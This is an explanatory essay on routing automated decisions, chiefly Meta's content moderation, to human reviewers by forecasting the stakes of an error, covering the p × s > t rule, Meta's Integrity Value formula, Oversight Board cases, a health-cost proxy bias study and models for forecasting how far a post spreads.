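# Predicting the stakes of a decision before choosing whether a human reviews it

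## Why the stakes of a decision have to be forecast

Many organisations let software make decisions that people once made, such as whether a social media post breaks the platform's rules, whether a payment is fraudulent, or how urgently a patient arriving at a hospital needs care. Most of them also keep human reviewers who can correct the software. The reviewers can read only a fraction of the cases, so the organisation needs a rule for choosing which decisions a person checks and how soon. This choice is called routing. On the fast path, the automated decision takes effect without a human check.

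A sensible rule would send human reviewers the cases where a mistake would do the most harm. That harm, the stakes of the case, usually depends on events that haven't happened yet when the case is routed, such as how many people will see a post or whether a patient will get worse. An organisation that wants to route by stakes must therefore forecast them, which takes a second piece of software. The primary model makes the decision, and the stakes estimator forecasts the harm that would follow if that decision were wrong. The estimator may be a trained model, a score or a handwritten rule.

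### More cases than reviewers

Content moderation, the work of finding and removing posts that break a platform's rules, is a large-scale example of the shortage of reviewers. *Bandits for Online Calibration* (Avadhanula, Abdul Baki and colleagues, 2022) describes the system at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. As of December 2021, around 15,000 reviewers checked over 2 million pieces of content a day, or about 130 each even if all of them worked every day. Those 2 million were a small fraction of the billions of items users shared daily. Risk models, some trained on past reviews and some as simple as a search for offensive phrases, flagged suspicious items. Software removed the clear violations, and people reviewed the rest of the flagged items. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites Facebook's count of 60 billion posts a month in the second quarter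 of 2023, again with about 15,000 reviewers. To read everything, each reviewer would have had to cover more than 130,000 posts a day.

Meta has since begun to replace that arrangement. Meta (2026) announced in March that over the next few years it would give more enforcement work to newer AI systems and rely less on outside contractors, while people kept a key role in the "highest risk and most critical decisions". Press accounts differ on the extent of the change. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, reported that AI already did 50% of review. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* dates a similar figure to 2025 and limits the target of more than 90% to some types of content.

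Meta defends the move by saying that its new systems make, on average, 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans, in a statement reproduced in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Employees in the same article describe "skeleton teams" and posts that the systems wrongly take down. The 13 percent comes from Meta's own tests and appears to be a plain average, in which a mistake on a post with ten viewers counts the same as one on a post with ten million.

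Either way, people will check a smaller share of decisions, and someone has to identify the "highest risk" ones before a reviewer has looked at them. Some can be recognised by type alone, such as appeals against disabled accounts, one of Meta's own examples. But knowing that a decision concerns an ordinary post isn't enough to tell whether it is high risk.

### Routing by uncertainty

A common way to ration reviewers relies on the primary model's own estimate of how likely it is to be wrong. Lykouris and Weng explain that moderation systems typically do this by setting two thresholds on the model's estimate of how harmful a post is. The software removes posts above the upper threshold, leaves up posts below the lower one, and sends the rest to a person. Meta's *How review teams work* gives the example of bullying, where the meaning of a remark often depends on the relationship between two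 people. When the software can't clearly classify a post, Meta sends it to reviewers with the right language and subject knowledge. The general idea of letting a classifier abstain for a fixed penalty goes back to papers that C. K. Chow published in 1957 and 1970.

The argument for reviewing borderline cases is that a second look does the most good where it is most likely to change the decision. Lykouris and Weng accept this when harm is normally distributed and equally variable within every type of post. When types differ, one that looks harmless on average but contains a few very bad posts may deserve a reviewer more than a borderline type whose posts are all much alike.

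A more basic problem than inefficiency is what the field calls the confident error, a wrong decision that the model rated as unlikely to be wrong. A rule that sends people only the cases with a high probability of error lets every confident error through without review. Lowering the cut-off sends reviewers a few more mistakes along with many sound decisions, and the mistakes below the new cut-off still go unreviewed.

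Even a perfectly calibrated model, whose predicted and observed error rates agree in every confidence band, makes confident errors. If it makes a million decisions, each with an estimated 1% chance of error, 10,000 will be wrong, and they will have the same score as the other 990,000.

Real models are often worse calibrated than that. In *Act or Escalate?*, DiSorbo and Ju (2026) tested eight language models on recorded human decisions about hotel bookings, loan applications, toxic comments and film preferences. Each model made a prediction, then either acted on it or passed the case to a person. The researchers first included a prediction's likely accuracy in the prompt and measured how often each model escalated at each level of accuracy. They then removed this hint and used the model's new escalation rate to infer the accuracy implied by its behaviour. In 201 of 304 pairings of a model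 with a set of cases (66%), the implied accuracy was higher than the actual accuracy.

Good averages can hide large errors. GPT-5-mini's overall implied accuracy of 80% nearly matched its actual 78%, but on particular sets of cases the implied figure ranged from 38 points too low, among the loans, to 27 points too high, among the toxic comments. The measure is indirect because it infers confidence from a tendency to escalate, and newer systems have overtaken all eight models. The findings are still relevant to content moderation because Meta now does much of that work with large language models, according to The Decoder.

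### Routing by stakes

Routing by stakes adds the quantity that a confidence score lacks. Let p be the probability that the automated decision is wrong, s the harm if it is wrong, and t the cost of a review, with s and t in the same unit. Letting the decision stand costs p × s on average. Sending it to a reviewer costs t. The rule follows:

**review if p × s > t**

DiSorbo and Ju prove a version of this. In their model, an automated agent minimises expected cost by escalating whenever its chance of being right falls below 1 − (labour cost ÷ error cost). The chance of being right is 1 − p, so this is the same condition, p > t/s. They also prove that a constant bias in the probability estimate, in either direction, raises the expected cost, and that a larger bias raises it more.

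Under the rule p > t/s, routing by uncertainty with a single cut-off on p is correct if every case has the same stakes. When an error costs four times as much as a review, the ratio that DiSorbo and Ju use to score the models' choices, the cut-off is a 25% chance of error. When an error costs a thousand times as much, the cut-off drops to 0.1%. *Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud* (2020) applies the same logic to payments, deriving a separate threshold for each transaction because the cost of a misclassification varies between them.

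In an invented example, a platform's primary model has decided to leave three posts up. The platform measures harm in views of rule-breaking posts, and it values a reviewer's time on one post at 200 such views. When it routes by uncertainty, it reviews any post with p above 0.10.

| Post | p | s (further views) | p × s | Routing by uncertainty | Routing by stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 1,000 | 20 | fast path | fast path |
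| B | 0.02 | 50,000 | 1,000 | fast path | review |
| C | 0.40 | 300 | 120 | review | fast path |

Suppose post B breaks the rules. The decision to keep it is then a confident error, and routing by uncertainty lets 50,000 people see the post. Routing by stakes sends it to a reviewer, even though the model gives it the same score as post A. The decision on post C is by far the most likely of the three to be wrong, but leaving it unreviewed would do little harm.

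Post A may also be a confident error, and the rule is designed to let it through. Routing by stakes accepts low-stakes mistakes so that reviewers have time for high-stakes ones. It still depends partly on the model's confidence. If the primary model had set p for post B at 0.001 instead of 0.02, the product would be 50 and the post would take the fast path. At that level of confidence, a post needs more than 200,000 expected views to get human review.

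Meta combines the two kinds of routing, according to its published descriptions. King and Gotimer (2020), in *How We Review Content*, wrote that software may remove content it rates as near-certain to break the rules, while less certain cases go to review teams. They also wrote that reviewers would become less likely to see low-severity reports about content that few people see or share. Meta now ranks its review queue by severity, how fast a post is spreading and how likely it is to break the rules.

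The rule makes three simplifications. It treats the reviewer as always right, but reviewers' mistakes make each review worth less. It treats review as immediate, but removing a post on its second day prevents only later views. It also holds t fixed, although adding a case to a crowded queue delays the others.

Lykouris and Weng propose an algorithm for crowded review queues. It estimates the loss from leaving a post unreviewed over its whole lifetime and sends the post to a person only if that loss, after weighting, exceeds a congestion cost, which is the number of similar posts already waiting. They measure each policy's average shortfall against a benchmark with the same limited reviewing capacity. The shortfall of an AI-only or a human-only policy grows at least in proportion to the longest lifetime of a post, while their algorithm's grows no faster than the square root of that lifetime.

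The harm s also depends on the type of mistake. If the software wrongly leaves a post up, the harm is to the people who see it, and if it takes down a lawful post, the harm is to the author. The same post can therefore have high stakes under one decision and low stakes under the other.

### Known and predicted stakes

The table above supplies s, but a working system has to obtain it, and cases differ in how much is on record at the time of routing. A bank knows the amount of a transfer but not how much of the money it will be unable to recover. A hospital knows a patient's age but not whether the patient will deteriorate, and a platform knows how many views an item has had but not how many more it will get.

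*QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021), which describes how Facebook simulates its review queues, contrasts content moderation with a call centre. A call centre knows the type of enquiry and the client's priority when a customer rings, so it can order its queue accordingly. Standard queueing theory likewise assumes that the cost of making each job wait is a known function when the job arrives. In moderation, that cost depends on the post's views, which change while it waits.

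The stakes also depend on severity. A post is already a threat or a bad joke when it goes up, but the platform learns which only when a reviewer reads it. Avadhanula and colleagues point out that Meta's system observes true severity only for items that people have reviewed, which excludes those on the fast path.

A platform that wants to minimise harm from rule-breaking posts cannot calculate that harm before review, because it does not yet know which posts break the rules. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (2025) defines the harm as the total number of views that rule-breaking posts collect before review. Its method instead uses each post's views multiplied by the predicted probability that the post breaks the rules.

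Recorded facts help to forecast the stakes, as early views help to predict later ones. But a known quantity can differ from the stakes themselves. A post with few views may be an hour old, and a small transfer may be the first of a series. Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* gives priority to viral, rule-breaking content that has the "potential to reach a large audience", which has to be predicted. Even the guarantee that Lykouris and Weng prove does not cover mistakes in forecasting reach, the number of views a post will receive, because their model takes the lifetime of each type of post as given and holds a post's harm per period constant.

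Mistakes in s matter most for confident errors, the cases that routing by stakes exists to catch. A confident error has a low p by definition, so only a large s can raise the product above t. If the estimator had forecast 5,000 views for post B, the product would have been 100 and no reviewer would have seen the post. Whether mistakes in s bring back the confident-error problem depends partly on how often the primary model and the stakes estimator are wrong on the same cases.

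The model that predicts s may need the same validation as the primary model, because a low forecast removes the human check, which is the last chance to correct the primary model. However, a low forecast does harm only when the primary decision is also wrong. The forecast also doesn't need to be very precise, because many different values lead to the same choice. For post B, with p at 0.02 and t at 200, every forecast above 10,000 views leads to review.

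## Choosing what the estimate should measure

The invented example with three posts measured harm in views of rule-breaking posts. By that measure, a thousand views of a crude insult count as the same amount of harm as a thousand views of a call to burn down a mosque. A platform that disagrees has to weight the views somehow, and a hospital or a bank has to pick its own unit. The quantity a stakes estimator learns to forecast, called its target, is nearly always a proxy, meaning something an organisation can count that stands in for a harm it can't.

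The choice of target comes first because accuracy can't make up for a poor target. An estimator that forecasts views perfectly will still send reviewers a widely seen insult ahead of a threat that only 300 people will see. The usual accuracy test won't expose this mistake because it compares the forecast with the post's actual views.

### Meta's three factors and its formula

Meta ranks posts by severity, virality and the likelihood that they break the rules. It defines severity as how likely the content is to lead to harm, online or offline. According to King and Gotimer, this ranking replaced a chronological queue.

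A list of factors doesn't settle how much of one should outweigh another. Avadhanula and colleagues give a formula for that, which they call Integrity Value. It expresses the value of taking down a rule-breaking post:

**Integrity Value = (predicted future views + constant) × severity**

The predicted views come from a model of how the audiences of similar posts have grown. Severity is a number that Meta assigns to each type of violation, with zero for a post that breaks no rule. The constant is a fixed number of views that Meta adds to every post.

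Likelihood has no separate term because predicted severity already accounts for it. The system predicts severity from its risk models' scores, and because a harmless post counts as zero, the prediction falls as a post becomes less likely to break a rule. A post with a 10% chance of being a severity-10 violation gets a predicted severity of about 1, the same as a post that is certain to be a severity-1 violation.

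For a post that would otherwise stay up, the score is therefore a version of p × s in which the severity term already includes p, and a confident error lowers the score in the same way.

### What the constant does

Avadhanula and colleagues explain that Meta tunes the constant so that severe violations get enough priority even when few people will see them. Suppose post A has 500,000 predicted views and a severity of 1, while post B has 300 predicted views and a severity of 10. Without the constant, post A scores 500,000 and post B scores 3,000, so a reviewer reaches the milder post first.

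Post B ranks first only if (300 + constant) × 10 is greater than 500,000 + constant. This simplifies to 9 × constant > 497,000, so the constant has to exceed about 55,200 views. The answer depends heavily on the severity scale:

| Severity of post B | Constant needed for post B to outrank post A |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 499,400 |
| 10 | about 55,200 |
| 100 | about 4,750 |

Meta therefore has to set the constant and the severity scale together. Avadhanula and colleagues publish neither. Data alone can't determine them, because someone has to decide how many viewers of a mild violation count as much as one viewer of a severe one.

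A large constant can also rank unseen posts too high. At 60,000, a severity-10 post that nobody will open scores 600,000 and outranks post A, which scores 560,000. That ordering makes sense if the post does harm without an audience, for example by helping two people plan an attack, but it wastes a reviewer's time if the harm comes only from people seeing the post.

It is also unclear how the constant affects the live queue. Meta's system ranks posts by how fast their Integrity Value is changing, following a result in queueing theory that favours the jobs that lose the most value per minute of delay. On a literal reading of that rule, the constant drops out of the ranking because it doesn't change over time. A post losing 100 potential views an hour loses 100 × severity in Integrity Value whatever the constant is. Avadhanula and colleagues do not explain how the constant still affects the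 ranking, although its purpose is to keep posts with few views to lose from being ranked too low.

Meta tested the ranking system in August 2021 against its predecessor, which used a single model for all types of violation. The new system combines many specialised risk models and keeps recalibrating them against reviewers' verdicts. With the same number of reviewers, it raised total Integrity Value by 13% (95% confidence interval 0.9% to 25.2%). The older system would have needed about 780,000 more hours of reviewing a year to match that. This 13% gain is a different measure from the 13% fewer mistakes that Meta claims for its newer AI systems.

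The test is evidence that the new system does better on Integrity Value, but not that Integrity Value is the right thing to pursue, because the test used it to measure both arms. The test could have produced the same 13% with a poor severity scale.

### Posts that no reviewer saw

The Oversight Board hears appeals against Meta's decisions on individual posts, and its rulings on those posts bind the company. Its published decisions sometimes describe what happened to a post before a person reviewed it.

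The Oversight Board's *Image of gender-based violence* (2023) concerns a photo of a woman with bruises on her face and body, which a Facebook user in Iraq posted in May 2021. The user joked in the caption that her husband had beaten her over a spelling mistake and that she got what she deserved. Meta later identified her as a Syrian activist beaten by people affiliated with the Assad government. The post drew about 20,000 views. In February 2023 a user reported it three times, and Meta's system automatically closed the reports after no reviewer had looked at the post within 48 hours. Meta concluded that the post broke its bullying and harassment rules and removed it only after the user appealed and the Board selected the case.

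It is tempting to read this as a failure of the three factors, but nobody can tell from the decision which signal ranked the post low. Meta told the Board that it weighs a series of signals, including virality and the severity of the type of violation, without giving the post's score on any of them. Several explanations fit the same facts:

- The post was nearly two years old when the reports arrived. If most of its views were behind it, a correct forecast of future views would have been small.
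- Meta may give this type of violation a low severity. The Board leaned this way, but wrote only that the lack of review "may indicate" it.
- The software may have rated the post as unlikely to break the rules. Meta has a classifier for bullying in Arabic, and the Board doubted how well Meta enforces the rule when the meaning depends on reading an image together with its caption.
- There may have been too few reviewers for the language, whatever the post scored.

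Meta did not answer one of the Board's 11 written questions, a request for regional enforcement data on this policy. That data might have narrowed the list.

Meta disclosed more in a different case, in which a second review could have corrected the wrongful removal of a post. It told the Oversight Board that the post was not reviewed again because it had a lower priority score than others in the queue for such reviews, and because of the capacity allocated to its market. In mid-2022 that queue had fewer than 50 Urdu-speaking reviewers, who also did other kinds of work. Two posts with equal stakes can therefore be treated differently because of their languages.

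#### The UK riots

The Oversight Board's *Posts Supporting UK Riots* (2025) deals with three Facebook posts from the summer of 2024, when rioters attacked mosques and housing for asylum seekers after the murder of three girls in Southport. One post called on people to smash mosques and set fire to buildings where migrants lived. The other two contained images, probably AI-generated, of a giant man chasing Muslim men and of Muslim men chasing a toddler. Each post had around 1,000 views.

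These posts took the fast path for a different reason from the Iraqi one. Users reported all three, and Meta's automated tools found them within the rules. When the users appealed, automated systems upheld the decisions. No human reviewed any of the posts until the Board chose the cases. The Board does not record whether a forecast of stakes played any part, so the cases aren't evidence that low reach kept the posts from a reviewer.

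Reach is a weak measure of the harm a post can do during unrest. The Board judged that even posts by people without influence could "go viral and do great harm" during the disorder, and that a single hateful post had a significant chance of inciting more unrest. A target based on views would have favoured other material, such as a false claim about the attacker that people shared more than six million times. That claim deserved attention, but so did a post that told 1,000 people to burn buildings while others were already burning them.

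Timing changed the stakes as well. A call to gather at a monument in Newcastle means something different during a week of riots, and a severity score assigned to a type of violation can't reflect that difference. Meta can separately declare a place high-risk and tighten its rules there, but it designated the UK on 6 August, after all three posts had gone up. Meta's *Posts Supporting UK Riots Bundle* (2024, updated June 2025) describes the signals that the company now checks before designating a crisis, including a rise in user reports and whether its standard detection tools are adequate. A forecast of stakes for a single post could use these signals, though they appear only once a crisis is under way.

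Earlier review would have corrected only one of the three decisions. When Meta's staff eventually reviewed the posts, they removed the text post and confirmed that the two images could stay. The Board overturned the decisions on the images too, and blamed reviewer guidance that it considered too formulaic and written mainly for text. Better routing doesn't help much when reviewers make the same mistake as the software.

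#### The Philippine protest video

The Oversight Board's *Protest Footage Paired With Pro-Duterte Chants*, also from 2025, is more similar to the 2023 case. After former Philippine president Rodrigo Duterte was arrested, someone added chants of his name to footage of a Serbian protest, so that it looked like a rally for him in the Netherlands. The original post received about 100,000 views. A user reported a reshared copy, and Meta told the Board that the report "was not prioritized for human review" and that it had closed the report without taking action.

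On appeal, however, a human reviewer did look at the post and left it up, and the Board agreed that it should stay. The Board faulted Meta for not adding a label warning that the video was altered. Meta applies that label only when someone escalates a post to its internal teams, so an ordinary reviewer would not have added it. The decision also gives no view count for the reshared copy, so the original's 100,000 views don't show that Meta ignored a post with high reach.

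Meta's software had also flagged the original as possible misinformation and queued it for fact-checkers, but the queue was too long and they never reached it. Meta explained that posts drop out of that queue after seven days because most views come in the first few days. The Board thought Meta should have marked the post as urgent because of the importance of the arrest and the number of similar videos in circulation. A forecast of one post's views includes neither factor.

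### Health cost in place of health need

The Board's cases are single posts, and Meta discloses little about how it scored them. Researchers studying American health care could measure the effects of a poor target because they knew the algorithm's purpose and had its scores and data on the patients' later health. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a commercial algorithm that selects patients for "high-risk care management", programmes that give people with complex illnesses extra appointments and dedicated nurses. The algorithm isn't a stakes estimator in the strict sense, because it doesn't guard an automated decision, but it is also meant to forecast who most needs scarce human attention.

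The algorithm used one year of a patient's insurance claims to forecast the cost of their care. At the large academic hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile of the score automatically became candidates for the programme. The hospital referred those above the 55th percentile to their own doctor, who considered whether they would benefit.

The researchers took 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White, from 2013 to 2015, and linked their scores to diagnoses, laboratory tests and vital signs. They then tested whether patients with the same score were equally sick on average regardless of race. With R for the risk score and H for a measure of health, the condition is

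**E[H | R, Black] = E[H | R, White]**

where E means the average. The condition failed. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8, a difference of 26.3%.

The algorithm predicted health costs accurately, according to *Dissecting algorithmic bias*, SCAN Health Plan's slides on the study. But cost is a distorted measure of illness. Black patients have less access to care, so less money is spent on treating them than on treating equally sick White patients. On average across the whole sample, Black patients had 58% more active illnesses than White patients (1.90 against 1.20), but their care cost only 12% more ($8,442 against $7,540), so an accurate forecast of cost misses most of the difference in health.

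Obermeyer and colleagues then estimated the effect on who gets help. In a simulation, they replaced healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two groups at the margin were equally sick. At the 97th percentile, the share of Black patients among those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This increase, often used to summarize the study, measures the gap between the algorithm and an ideal in which Black and White patients with the same score are equally sick. It is not a result that any hospital achieved by changing the target.

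The team tested several alternative algorithms with other targets and judged each by how far it reduced the excess illness of Black patients at a given score, according to *Research Insights*, NIHCM's summary of the work. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, a later analysis of the same problem, reports that predicting a more direct measure of medical need instead of spending made the scores more accurate and more equitable. Accuracy here is measured against need, which the programme was supposed to find.

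*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out that this evidence concerns one algorithm at one academic medical centre. Obermeyer and colleagues consider that algorithm typical of an approach that hospitals and government agencies use widely. Any system that forecasts spending will underrate the needs of people who have trouble getting care, whatever the details of its software, but the size of the gap could differ elsewhere.

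A count of diagnosed conditions is a better target but still a proxy, because it omits illnesses that no doctor has found, which are probably more common among people with poor access to care. Health systems also assume that the sickest patients will benefit most from the programme, which may not be true of someone whose illness nursing cannot slow. Similarly, an estimate used to route decisions to human review should measure the harm that a reviewer could still prevent, rather than all the harm that might occur.

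### Questions to ask of a proposed target

**Whose harm does the estimate count?** Predicted cost is a reasonable target for an insurer that wants to spend less, but a poor one for a patient who is ill and can't get an appointment. Each month, an AI tool at the University of California, Los Angeles, picks about 250 of some 480,000 primary care patients for a programme that aims to reduce their use of care, according to the trial record *Evaluation of AI Cost Prediction Model to Enroll Patients in Complex Care*. Patients must have high predicted costs over the next 12 months to enter the trial, according to the trial-listing site Syfrah. That target suits the programme's aim, but someone who used the same list to find the sickest patients would run into the problem that Obermeyer and colleagues found.

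A post's view count includes only the people who see it, but the post may harm others, such as a woman pictured in it or people who live in a building it names.

The forecast should start at the moment of review, since a reviewer can't undo views that have already happened. The Iraqi photo's 20,000 views are therefore mostly irrelevant to whether it deserved a reviewer in February 2023. It is harder to decide how far ahead to forecast. A window of a few days captures most of a post's views but misses later ones if the post resurfaces when the news changes. A 12-month cost forecast gives no weight to a disease that will become serious in five years.

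**Does the harm grow with the number of people affected?** Integrity Value rises linearly with views, so once views far exceed the constant, a hundred times the audience means roughly a hundred times the estimated harm. This is plausible for a scam advert but fits incitement less well. Suppose each reader of a call to violence has a 1 in 10,000 chance of acting on it. The chance that at least one reader acts is about 10% with 1,000 readers and almost 100% with 100,000, so a hundredfold larger audience makes an attack about ten times as likely. Scoring by views alone would underrate the smaller post by a factor of ten relative to the larger one, although more attackers can do more damage, which would narrow the gap.

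A threat against one person does much of its harm as soon as that person reads it. The constant allows for this, but the published formula uses the same constant for every type of violation. A separate constant for each type would let a platform treat a threat as harmful even with one reader and spam as harmless until it spreads.

Harm can also build up across posts that each look minor. The Philippine video was one of many versions, and a fact-checking organisation told the Oversight Board that the versions were part of an organised campaign. An estimator that scores each copy separately will give them all a low forecast unless its target includes the views of near-identical posts.

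## Forecasting how far a post will spread

To compute Integrity Value, the score used in its review queue, Meta needs to forecast how many more views each post will get. *Popularity Prediction for Social Media over Arbitrary Time Horizons* (Haimovich, Karamshuk and colleagues, 2022) describes a forecasting model that researchers at Meta and the London School of Economics built partly for content moderation. Makhijani and colleagues wrote that Facebook could use the model's forecasts to set review priorities. The live queue may use a different model, but this one shows how a platform can make such forecasts.

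A label such as "viral" is too crude for moderation, because the system has to compare posts that are all likely to spread widely. Reviewers may reach a post in an hour or in two days, so the forecast has to work for any period. Updating it also has to take little compute, since a post keeps getting views while it waits for review.

### Views that lead to more views

The model is a Hawkes process, a self-exciting process in which each event makes further events more likely for a while. Here the events are views. When someone sees a post and shares it, some of their friends see it too, so each view slightly raises the rate of new views. This effect fades with time, and a post dies out because new views don't fully make up for the fading.

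Haimovich and colleagues prove that the expected number of views between a time s and a later time t is

**E[N(t) − N(s) | F_s] = (1/α) × (1 − e^(−α(t−s))) × λ(s)**

The symbols mean the following:

- s is the moment of the forecast, and t is the end of the period it covers.
- N(s) is the number of views the post has by time s, so N(t) − N(s) is the number it gains between s and t.
- F_s is the history of the post's views up to s, and E[… | F_s] is the average over all the futures that the model allows, given that history.
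- λ(s) is the rate at which views are arriving at time s, for example in views per hour.
- α sets how fast that rate dies away. The paper calls it the "effective growth exponent", but a larger α means that the post fades sooner.
- e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718.

On average, the post gets λ(s) views an hour at time s and λ(s) × e^(−αu) views an hour u hours later. The formula above adds up these rates from s to t.

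Suppose a post is getting 1,000 views an hour and α = 0.05 an hour. Over an unlimited period the middle term becomes 1, so the expected number of further views is 1,000 ÷ 0.05 = 20,000. Over the next 24 hours the middle term is 1 − e^(−1.2), or about 0.70, which gives about 14,000 views, with about 5,200 of them in the first six hours. A reviewer who removes the post a day from now can therefore prevent only about 6,000 views.

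The model sets α = β(1 − ρ), where β is the rate at which the effect of a single view fades and ρ is the average number of further views that one view directly triggers. ρ has to be below 1, or the post would keep spreading forever. With β = 0.25 an hour and ρ = 0.8, α is 0.05, as in the example. If ρ is really 0.9, which is one eighth higher, α is 0.025 and the post will get 40,000 further views instead of 20,000.

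Haimovich and colleagues chose an exponential fade partly for speed. Once α is known, the post's past affects the forecast only through its current rate of views. *SEISMIC* (2015), an earlier self-exciting model for tweets, uses a power-law fade and has to go back through every past event to make a forecast. When the Meta team timed a version of it, it took 4,000 times as long on posts with millions of events as on posts with a handful. Their own model took the same time for every post.

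Because of this simplicity, the expected rate can only fall, but real posts don't always behave that way. One example from the paper is a Facebook page post that had several bursts of views, some of them days after it went up. But across many posts, the average rate of new views fell roughly exponentially over several days, with a daily rise and dip on top.

### Two trained models in place of one formula

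The team trained two models on past posts rather than just estimating λ(s) and α for each post and putting them into the formula, because they found it more accurate to use other information as well, such as the post's author. Both models use gradient-boosted decision trees, which are long series of small trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it.

One model forecasts how many views the post will gain over a fixed reference period, such as one day. The other forecasts α. The formula then converts the forecast for the reference period, d*, into a forecast for any other period, d:

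**views within d = views within d\* × (1 − e^(−αd)) ÷ (1 − e^(−αd\*))**

If the one-day forecast is 14,000 and α is 0.05, the six-hour forecast is 14,000 × 0.26 ÷ 0.70, or about 5,200, the same as before.

The second model learns α from past posts whose α is known. The team calculated a post's α as 1 divided by its average age at the time of each view. If a post's views came on average 20 hours after it went up, its α is 1 ÷ 20, or 0.05 per hour.

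### What helps before and after the first views

The two models use 1,889 inputs about each post. Haimovich and colleagues measured how much each group of inputs contributed to accuracy on posts that the models had not seen in training. The table lists the main groups.

| Information | Share of importance for the number of views | Share of importance for α |
|---|---|---|
| Views of the post so far | 53% | 26% |
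| Views of the page's other posts | 9% | 32% |
| Facts about the page, such as its number of followers | 16% | 32% |
| Facts about the content, such as language and media type | 1% | 2% |

The post's own early views are the best guide to how many more it will get soon. The page's size and record are better guides to how long the post will last. The post's content adds almost nothing to the forecast, although the study used only 23 facts about it, none of which captured what the post meant.

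These shares pool forecasts made at many ages, including some made after the post had thousands of views. *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (Martin, Hofman and colleagues, 2016) is a better guide for a post that nobody has seen yet. The study tried to forecast the number of retweets for 852 million tweets with links from February 2015, using only what was known before each tweet went out. It scored the forecasts by R², the share of the variation in outcomes that a forecast explains, which is 1 for perfect forecasts and 0 for always guessing the average.

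Models that used only information about the content had an R² below 0.05, even when that information included how well the same link had done before. With simple facts about the account, such as its number of followers, R² rose to nearly 0.2. Adding the average number of retweets on the account's past tweets raised it to 0.42. The best result was 0.48, on the 183 million tweets for which all the information was available.

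When a post goes up, the forecast of its spread depends mostly on who posted it, which is awkward for moderation. A threat and a harmless photo from the same new account with 40 followers both get a low forecast.

Once people start to share the post, the speed of sharing becomes the best signal. Cheng, Adamic and colleagues (2014), in *Can Cascades be Predicted?*, studied 150,572 public Facebook photos that users had reshared at least five times, and used the first five reshares of each photo to predict whether it would reach ten. Half of them did, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. A model that used only the timing of the early reshares and views was right 78% of the time, and a model that used only the content was right 56% of the time. Combining all the features raised accuracy to 79.5%.

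### The test on Facebook posts

Haimovich and colleagues tested their model on two sets of public posts from Facebook pages, which are the accounts of companies, celebrities and other public bodies:

- The October 2020 set had 100,000 posts that moderators had reviewed and found to be within the rules.
- The November 2019 set had 200,000 posts chosen at random.

The team followed both sets for up to two months. They used the October 2020 posts to test forecasts of a post's whole future audience, and compared their model with SEISMIC-CF, a version of SEISMIC adapted to Facebook.

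| Forecasts | Median error, new model | Median error, SEISMIC-CF | Rank correlation, new model | Rank correlation, SEISMIC-CF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 56.5% | 69.8% | 0.821 | 0.769 |
| Posts with under 1,000 views | 65.1% | 80.2% | 0.713 | 0.633 |
| Posts with over 1,000 views | 55.2% | 68.5% | 0.796 | 0.744 |
| Made within 24 hours of posting | 45.1% | 66.7% | 0.824 | 0.752 |
| Made later | 57.3% | 73.7% | 0.821 | 0.762 |

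A median error of 56.5% means that half the forecasts missed by more than that share of the true figure. For a post that gets 20,000 views, an error of that size would mean a forecast of 8,700 or 31,300. Rank correlation measures how well the forecasts put posts in order, where 1 is a perfect order and 0 is no relation. If the paper's symbol τ stands for Kendall's version, as it usually does, a score of 0.821 means the model put about 91% of pairs of posts in the right order.

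The new model did best in every row, but its advantage may come mostly from having more information rather than from its formula. SEISMIC-CF uses the post's history and assumes that everyone who shares the post has the same number of followers. The new model also uses information about the page, its earlier posts and much else.

The November 2019 posts allow a fairer test of the formula. On those posts, the team compared their model with separate models, each trained for one period, such as 12 hours or four days. For periods longer than a day, the formula did about as well as the separate models. A platform can therefore keep a handful of models instead of one for every period without losing much accuracy.

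The row for early forecasts is odd because later forecasts have more history to use and should be more accurate. Haimovich and colleagues don't explain the result. If the error counts only future views, one possible explanation is that many posts get few views after the first day, so missing by a few hundred views is a large percentage error.

More important for routing, "over 1,000 views" is a low threshold. The team put the total for the October 2020 posts in the hundreds of billions of views, or more than a million per post on average. The group with over 1,000 views therefore includes both ordinary posts and very widely viewed ones, and errors for the latter could be much larger than the median of 55.2%.

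The paper also lists root mean squared errors, which give the most weight to the biggest misses. The new model's error is 2.0 million views, about the same as the average audience. The figures for SEISMIC-CF cannot all be right. Its error on all posts must lie between its errors on the less popular posts (16 million) and the more popular ones (24 million), but the paper lists it as 6.5 million.

All of these posts came from pages, and every post in the October 2020 set had passed review. Cheng and colleagues found that photos from ordinary users were harder to forecast than photos from pages. Their model was right just under 70% of the time for users and more than 80% for pages. Rule-breaking posts that Meta takes down are even harder to test on, because nobody sees how far they would have spread.

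### Why the order can be right when the sizes are wrong

Forecasts can have a rank correlation above 0.8 and still typically miss by more than half because audiences differ so much in size. A forecast that is wrong by a factor of two rarely ranks a post with 500 views above one with 500,000.

In *Predicting the popularity of online content* (2008), Szabo and Huberman compared the views of 7,146 YouTube videos after five days with their views after 30. The correlation was 0.92 on a logarithmic scale, where going from 100 to 1,000 counts as the same step as going from 10,000 to 100,000, but 0.7 in plain view counts. They attribute the difference to chance, which they say changes a video's audience in proportion to its size. If bad luck halved every audience, a video that would have had 100 views would lose 50, and one that would have had a million would lose 500,000.

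In an invented example, a model forecasts the further views of four posts, all of which the software has left up.

| Post | Forecast views | Actual views | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 400 | 1,000 | 60% |
| E | 2,000 | 5,000 | 60% |
| F | 9,000 | 20,000 | 55% |
| G | 40,000 | 100,000 | 60% |

The forecasts rank the posts in the correct order, but their median error is 60%. Whether the errors matter depends on how the platform uses the forecasts. If reviewers have time for two posts and choose the two with the highest forecasts, they correctly choose F and G. If the platform instead uses the rule p × s > t, with p at 0.02 and a review worth 200 views as before, a post gets a reviewer only if its forecast is above 10,000 views. Post F should get one but doesn't, because its forecast is too low.

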